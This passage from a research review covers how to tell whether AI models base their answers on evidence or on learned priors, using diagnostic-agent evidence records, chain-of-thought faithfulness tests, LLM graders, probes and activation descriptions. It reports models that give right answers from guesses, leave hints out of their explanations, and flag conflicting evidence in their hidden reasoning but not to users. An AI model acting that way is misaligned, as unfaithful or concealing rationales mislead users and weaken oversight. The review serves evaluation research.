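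The table groups the online shop results by whether the agent named the right component and fault, and whether its evidence was complete. Two columns were calculated from the published rates by subtraction.

| Model | Right, evidence complete | Right, evidence incomplete | Wrong, evidence complete | Wrong, evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 33% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56% | 16% | 8% | 20% |
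| Qwen3-14B | 33% | 9% | 22% | 36% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses lacked some of the required evidence. In the ticket service, it reached the right answer without complete evidence in 29% of all cases.

In one such run, an agent investigated the shop's product catalogue, whose slower responses had gone from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. It correctly reported an artificial delay in the code but never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause. Another agent correctly reported that a service was using the wrong port to reach its database. It had tested the connection, which was refused, but never looked up which port the database used. A stopped database could also have caused the refusal.

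Wang and colleagues checked 100 correct but incomplete runs by hand to see whether their measure was too strict. In 5 of them, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed. In 73, it had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to the faulty setting. In the other 22, the agent guessed while the evidence still fitted several causes.

Those 22 runs come closest to answering from a base rate. An agent that stops at an error message may have good reason to be confident, because the message can have a very high likelihood ratio, but an engineer still has to find the faulty setting to repair it. The sample combined runs from three models. If its proportions hold for GPT-5 alone, the guesses make up about 7% of that model's cases in the online shop.

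An agent that guesses may not be relying on a base rate. It may have picked the fault that most resembled the symptoms. To find out, an evaluator could give the agent only the opening description and no tools, then compare its answers with the original guesses. This control also tests whether the benchmark can be solved without investigation. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which simple rules, or priors without any data from the failed system, scored highly on some root-cause benchmarks.

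### When the program decides what the model reads

An agent consists of a model and a program that passes it information and carries out its actions, and either can cause missing evidence. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in several such programs. It diagnosed 84% of the shop's failures correctly with each of two programs, Reflection and OpenCode, but completed the evidence in 68% of cases with Reflection and 81% with OpenCode.

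Bi and colleagues compared five published agents, whose programs prescribe part of the investigation, with three simpler set-ups that let the model direct the investigation. The comparison used 90 failures from eight public collections. Averaged over three models, the simpler set-ups ranked a correct component first in 65% to 77% of cases, and the published agents did so in 16% to 53%. One published agent, FoA, makes the model choose among built-in procedures, so the model never receives the logs if the chosen procedure has no step for reading them.

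The logs can be decisive. In one failure, an online shop's cart service recorded that the inventory service had refused its calls 43 times before the incident and 609 times during it. A model given this record with the rest of the evidence cited it and correctly blamed the inventory service. An evaluator should therefore record what the program made available as well as what the model requested.

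A program can also impose a rule of thumb that has the same effect as a strong prior. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) instructed their model to prefer the cause whose first abnormal measurement came earliest. When they deleted this rule, the share of fully correct answers on 78 cases rose from 14% to 24%. They ran this comparison only once and did not test its statistical significance. Still, some of the earlier errors probably came from the rule rather than from the model's learned preferences.

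### Classifying the reasoning failures

A record of requests shows what an agent inspected, and the agent's written reasoning may show where the investigation went wrong. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) defines 16 kinds of reasoning failure in root-cause analysis, including anchoring on one hypothesis, relying on insufficient evidence and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts. The study used GPT-5 to check 3,073 runs by older open models for these failures. Runs in which it found anchoring or a failure to update were at least 45% less likely to contain a correct diagnosis. This does not prove that the failures caused the errors, because a difficult case may produce both.

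Surprisingly, insufficient evidence was more common in runs that contained a correct diagnosis. The models had to offer three hypotheses, and a run counted as correct if any one was right. A model could support a correct first hypothesis well and then add two poorly supported ones to complete the list, so the run would count as both correct and poorly supported. Evaluators can avoid this by judging the evidence for each hypothesis separately.

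Gopal and Krishnan asked whether the available data supported the right answer. They gave an auditing model the correct answer and had it search for a chain of evidence leading to it. They attributed the error to reasoning if the model found one and to ambiguous data if it didn't. The model's labels agreed well with those of two engineers (kappa 0.70 and 0.92), who also knew the answers.

An auditor who knows the answer is prone to hindsight bias, as are physicians who know how a case ended. The component at fault had abnormal measurements in 69 of the 70 cases, but a failure often produces abnormal measurements in other components too. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge that a chain built backwards from the answer might not have singled out that answer beforehand, so they treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum.

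### What a record can prove

A complete record can prove that a model never saw a piece of evidence. If the record contains every prompt and tool response, and the three-second pause appears in none of them, the diagnosis cannot have depended on seeing the pause. If the model later claims to have found the pause in the code, that explanation is false. For the proof to hold, the evaluator must check that no other response revealed the same fact. Cloud-OpsBench's annotators overlooked such responses and so missed a valid route in 5 of the 100 runs. The model must also not have seen the case in training.

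The reverse does not hold, because a model can receive evidence and ignore it. Qwen3-14B collected everything it needed in 22% of the shop's failures and still gave the wrong answer. When the answer is right, the record is even harder to interpret. A model that guesses the fault from the first symptom and then runs routine checks without using the results would leave the same record as a model that bases its diagnosis on those checks.

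An evidence swap can distinguish these two models, and stored tool responses make the swap fairly easy to run. In the product catalogue case, the evaluator could replace the three-second pause in the stored code with a loop that wastes processor time, then run the agent again. An agent that opens the altered code and still reports an artificial delay has not used what it read. The loop would also increase processor load, so the evaluator would have to change the stored alerts to match.

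If a model did not request a piece of evidence, the evaluator can supply it and ask for the diagnosis again. If Kimi K2 Thinking recognizes the leukaemia once it sees the blood count, its mistake was stopping too early. If it still diagnoses only pneumonia and septic shock, requesting the test would not have been enough.

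## What written explanations and internal activity can show

A model that bases its diagnosis on a test result and one that ignores the result can make the same requests and write the same rationale. The rationale helps an evaluator only if it is faithful. Researchers have tested whether explanations are faithful, with mostly discouraging results.

### Influences that models leave out

In the standard test, an evaluator adds a hint to a question, such as "an expert thinks the answer is B", and selects the cases where the model's answer changes to B. A faithful explanation of those answers would mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that features of this kind could steer a model's answers without appearing in its explanations, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recount in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*. In 2025, Yanda Chen and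 colleagues tested models trained to reason before answering. These models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

Whether a model acknowledges a hint depends partly on where the hint comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result. For answers that matched those leanings, the researchers had another model check whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

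All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. The rates overstate how much the models left out, because some answers would have matched the user's leanings anyway, leaving no decision to record. But this should affect messages and tool results about equally. A clinical agent is in a similar position when it retrieves a record that contains an earlier doctor's diagnosis.

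*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested eleven models with hints that they had to work out, and the models tended to write out that work even when they could have done it silently. However, a model needs no intermediate steps to use a base rate, as when it names pneumonia for a cough and a fever.

A learned base rate is not in the prompt, so an evaluator cannot remove it and compare the answers. The hint experiments show causation because adding the hint changes the answer. They also show that something can influence an answer without appearing in the rationale. It is reasonable to infer that learned base rates do the same, but the experiments did not test this.

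### Checking a rationale against the case

An evaluator can check whether the case supports each claim in the rationale. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes such a check, but nobody has yet tested the rubric's reliability. Raters separate documented findings from inferences and general medical knowledge. They count a claim about the patient as unsupported if the record does not contain it, however plausible it is. This check would have caught ECR-Agent's reference to a past pneumothorax that the edit had removed from the case.

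Checking a rationale against the record would not catch one that cites true findings the model did not rely on. Suppose a model reads the altered case of the young man with chest pain and answers pneumothorax, citing his smoking, shortness of breath, fast heartbeat, and low blood oxygen, all of which are in the record. If the model gives pneumothorax a 90% chance both before and after the evaluator deletes those four findings, they were not the reason for its answer.

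A reader could have become suspicious without deleting anything. Breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen are also common in pulmonary embolism, so they hardly help to choose between the two diagnoses. The old clot does help, but the rationale leaves it out. The rubric gives 2 out of 5 for completeness to a response that omits one critical item, such as a decisive finding, if the omission materially weakens the conclusion. Passing this check proves little, though, because GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding in many of its errors on MedEinst.

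The evaluator can also swap the finding and compare the two rationales. If the diagnosis changes but the model cites the same findings, the rationale omits whatever changed the answer. If the diagnosis stays the same and the model now explains why the clot doesn't matter, the rationale may resemble the students' explanations of Tom W.'s career, which fitted whatever they had been told. The swap shows whether the finding affected the diagnosis, but even if the diagnosis and rationale both change as they should, that doesn't prove the rationale describes how the finding had its effect.

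Asking the model what would change its answer is less reliable. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested this on systems that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. Several gave plausible rationales, but changing the facts they named often did not change the decision as they had predicted. Jiang and colleagues cite a similar study in which models often mispredicted how changing the prompt would affect their answers.

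### Deleting what the rationale cites

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) measured how often the concepts a model cites affect its answer. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and named the key concepts behind each answer. The researchers deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, as in the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome. It cited the girl's facial features, her heart defect and her mother's substance use. Deleting the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but deleting either of the other two details did not.

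Even the 23.3% may be too high, because models sometimes change their answers when the question stays the same. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the models gave their usual answer in about 88% of runs on average. If the deletion test used the same settings, at least 12% of the answers would have changed with nothing deleted, about half of the changes observed. In the newborn's case, the test also counted deleting "DiGeorge syndrome" as changing the answer, although the printed case never mentions the syndrome.

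Chance could also explain why deletions changed 39.8% of incorrect answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. Bolla and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that correct answers can come from shortcuts. But a model that is unsure of a question is more likely both to get it wrong and to change its answer at random. Asking the unaltered question again would provide the missing control by measuring how often answers change without a deletion.

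Redundant findings distort the result in the other direction, as they do whenever an evaluator removes one finding at a time. The same problem affects an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, described in a review by Jiang and colleagues, that removed single steps from the written reasoning of three models answering medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removals improved answers about as often as they harmed them. Both deletion tests are causal, but a model may still have used something whose deletion had no effect.

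### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared the effect of each reasoning step with how important it looks, using small models on mathematics problems. After every step, they let the model continue 50 times and measured how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, a remark about checking for an error left that rate unchanged. In a later, similarly worded remark, the model found a wrong sign, which raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

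The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best model did better than chance, but reached only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. After training on examples, the models reached about half of that maximum for solutions with a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% for solutions with a right one. This is a problem for detecting diagnoses that rest on a base rate, because many of them are correct.

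In another experiment, a small Qwen3 model judged 100 moral dilemmas. At least one written step clearly affected the answer in 58% of its responses when the prompt didn't suggest an answer, but in only 15% when it did. The suggestion had usually determined the answer before the model wrote anything.

An evaluator can apply this method to diagnosis by repeatedly asking the model for a diagnosis before it writes its rationale. If it names pneumothorax 95% of the time, the rationale can hardly have produced the answer. But the model has already read the case, so it may have used the findings without writing about them. Repeating the measurement with the findings removed from the case would show how much of the 95% comes from the model's prior. The evaluator can measure the causal effect of a step in the rationale by letting the model continue from different points. A reader's rating of the step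 only correlates with that effect.

### Disclosing a conflict

A model can tell the user when the evidence contradicts what it has learned. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested how often five models do this. They chose exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five usually answered correctly, and had a language model write a document supporting a plausible wrong answer to each. They also used two existing collections of such conflicts. The five models read the document, wrote a short justification and chose an answer.

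In most question sets, the models usually followed the document. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications mentioned it. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least often. GPT-5.4 disclosed the conflict most often. Gemini and two open models flagged it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification for the user, so some users would never have learned of it.

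Responses that flagged the conflict mostly kept the model's own answer. Luo and colleagues changed the document deliberately, so its effect on the answers is causal, but the link between flagging the conflict and keeping the answer is only a correlation. An answer that contradicts the document needs more explanation, so the choice of answer may lead to the flagging rather than the reverse.

In a second experiment, the models used the false documents in realistic tasks such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The plausibility ratings came from the models, and experts might have rated the documents differently. Still, the unflagged documents were probably the ones a user was least likely to question.

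Disclosing the conflict would be just as useful in a diagnosis where the base rate outweighs the case evidence. A rationale might state that the old clot points to an embolism but that pneumothorax remains more likely because it is more common in young men. A doctor could then check that judgement. If the rationale doesn't mention the conflict, the doctor cannot tell whether the model took the clot into account.

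### Graders with priors of their own

Most evaluators don't have time to read thousands of rationales, so they often use a language model as the grader. The grader may have the same prior as the model it grades. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 graders would follow an answer key that contradicted what they had learned. They replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one and wrote two candidate answers, one matching each reference. A grader that follows the key should accept only the candidate that matches the wrong reference.

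The table shows accuracy on science questions. The random replacements were often absurd, while the plausible ones were wrong but sensible. Each replacement type had its own set of questions, so accuracy with the original key differs slightly between the two types.

| Grader | Original key → random replacement | Original key → plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |
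| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |

With a replaced key, a grader that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and one that relied entirely on its own knowledge would score 0%. Llama scored 36.2%, so it accepted many answers that contradicted the key. The other set-ups lost less accuracy, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets.

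To find the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions that a grader had answered wrongly and replaced the key with the grader's own answer. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Because only the key changed, this is good evidence that the conflict between the key and the graders' own knowledge caused the loss. A failure to understand the task does not explain the errors, since the graders could follow a wrong key when it matched their own answers. More detailed instructions and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

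This matters for evidence swaps because the answer key for an altered case deliberately differs from the usual diagnosis. A grader that shares the bias toward pneumothorax may accept it for the altered case and reject pulmonary embolism. The evaluator would then underestimate persistence and count some correct revisions as errors. The distortion is probably closer to that in the plausible column than in the random one, since a sound key for an altered case makes medical sense.

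The simplest remedy is to have the model choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, so that a program can compare the answer with the key. If the answers are free text, the evaluator should first test the grader with swapped keys, as Lee and colleagues did, and have clinicians check a sample. The evaluator should also correct the grader's agreement with the clinicians for chance. An audit of 21 grading models, cited in the review by Jiang and colleagues, found that uncorrected agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa.

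### Probes

If a model's text is an unreliable guide to its reasons, its internal activity may be a better one. This activity is the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes its input. An evaluator can label many answers for some property, such as correctness, and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new answers, the activity contains information about that property.

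*Mirage Probes* uses this method to predict whether a vision-language model would have given the same answer without the image. The researchers asked the model each question with and without its image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage" if the output without the image stated that the image was missing. They then rephrased the questions to find pairs with the same image and nearly the same wording but opposite labels, so that the probe could not succeed by detecting the topic alone.

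Across three benchmarks, a probe that used only the activity recorded with the image was right 72% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 65% and 52% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. The activity thus contains some information that the words don't, but not enough to judge an individual answer reliably.

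Another version of the probe used the difference between activity with and without the image, and it reached 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen. These results are less impressive than they look because the label depends on what the model wrote without the image, and the activity recorded without the image probably reflects that response.

Both versions show only correlation, as the paper acknowledges. The label is also imperfect, because a model can read an image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed. To adapt the method to diagnosis, an evaluator could run evidence swaps on many cases and train a probe to predict which diagnoses will persist. The test cases should involve diseases that the probe has not seen in training, because it might otherwise learn only to recognize particular diseases, such as pneumonia.

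*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes of a model's internal activity predicted its use of planted hints as well as a language model that read the full written reasoning did. Probes applied after the reasoning was complete did better than the language model.

But a model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can find in it. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) trained probes to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images from the activity of unaltered models. Gemma-4B answered 57% correctly on average across three benchmarks, while a probe on its activity reached 79%. The model may have contained the right answer without using it. Or the probe, which trained on up to 1,000 such questions, may have learned which answers they usually have. The text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions had learned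 this. Training the same probe on activity recorded without the images would help distinguish these explanations.

### Measuring reliance on the supplied text

Researchers can get causal evidence by altering the internal activity and observing what changes. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, did this to find out how models use the text they are given. A model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, which it eventually converts into scores for the possible next words. Some combinations of these numbers barely affect the scores. The researchers shuffled the values of the least influential 5% of combinations between text positions in four consecutive layers.

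They then tested the models on passages that contradicted a known fact, and on questions about cities without a passage. As a control, they shuffled other parts of the activity enough to do similar damage to the model's general ability to predict text. The table shows how often each model preferred the intended answer, which was the passage's answer in the first task and the true answer in the second.

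| Model and task | Unaltered | Least influential part shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, contradicting passage | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passage | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts about cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shuffle severely disrupted Qwen's use of the passage but left its recall almost intact. The effect was smaller in Llama. Strengthening this part of the activity made both models follow the passage more, at least up to a point, and weakening it made them follow the passage less. These results show that this activity helps cause the models to use supplied text. Disrupting it did not specifically promote the remembered answer, though, because an unrelated wrong answer gained about as much.

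Kuleshova and colleagues turned the finding into a score, the share of the activity's overall size that lies in this part. They combined this score with an existing measure of how strongly stored knowledge steers each word, and used the result to detect statements that a source document does not support. On question answering and summarization, with six models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, the detector mostly matched or outperformed the alternatives.

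A low score correlates with unsupported statements but does not prove that a particular statement came from memory. The detector also averages over the whole response, so a model that copies many findings into its rationale could score high on reliance on the text even if the diagnosis itself came from the prior. An evaluator would have to examine the score at the words that name the disease and then check it against evidence swaps.

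### Descriptions of internal activity in words

Several methods are meant to make a target model's internal activity easier to read by describing it in ordinary language. They feed the activity into a second language model, the describer, and ask it a question about the activity. But the describer may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the activity.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods for describing a target model's internal activity in words. The usual benchmark consists of factual questions about something in the target model's input, such as the currency of a country. As a control, the researchers gave a model the input text and the question without any internal activity. With Llama, the better of the two methods averaged 64%, the same as the control. With a Mistral model,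 the method averaged 61% and the control 68%. On these tasks, the descriptions therefore contained nothing that someone could not have worked out from the input alone.

A second control used facts found only in the target's training data. Li and colleagues trained the target on three sets of biographies of invented people and asked the describer about them. The better method named the right country 72% of the time when attributes such as country and favourite food fitted the person's name, as they often do in real life. Its accuracy was 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and 0% when both the names and the attributes were made up.

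The describer had evidently been guessing the country from the name, which is the same error that evidence swaps look for in diagnoses.

The researchers also reversed the arrangement and gave only the describer the knowledge about the invented people. The describer still named the attributes correctly between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. None of these correct answers could have come from the target, because it had never learned the attributes. Some were lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

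Changing what each model knows shows causally where the descriptions come from. Even an accurate description does not, on its own, show what caused the target's answer. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters. Larger describers might do better, or they might only guess better.

For a diagnosis, the evaluator should ask the describer the same question twice, once with the target's activity and once with only the text of the case. If the describer answers both times that the patient probably has pneumothorax, the description adds nothing. Cases in which the target and the describer reach different diagnoses from the same text are more informative. If the describer, given the target's activity, reports the target's diagnosis instead of its own, it has probably read something from the activity.
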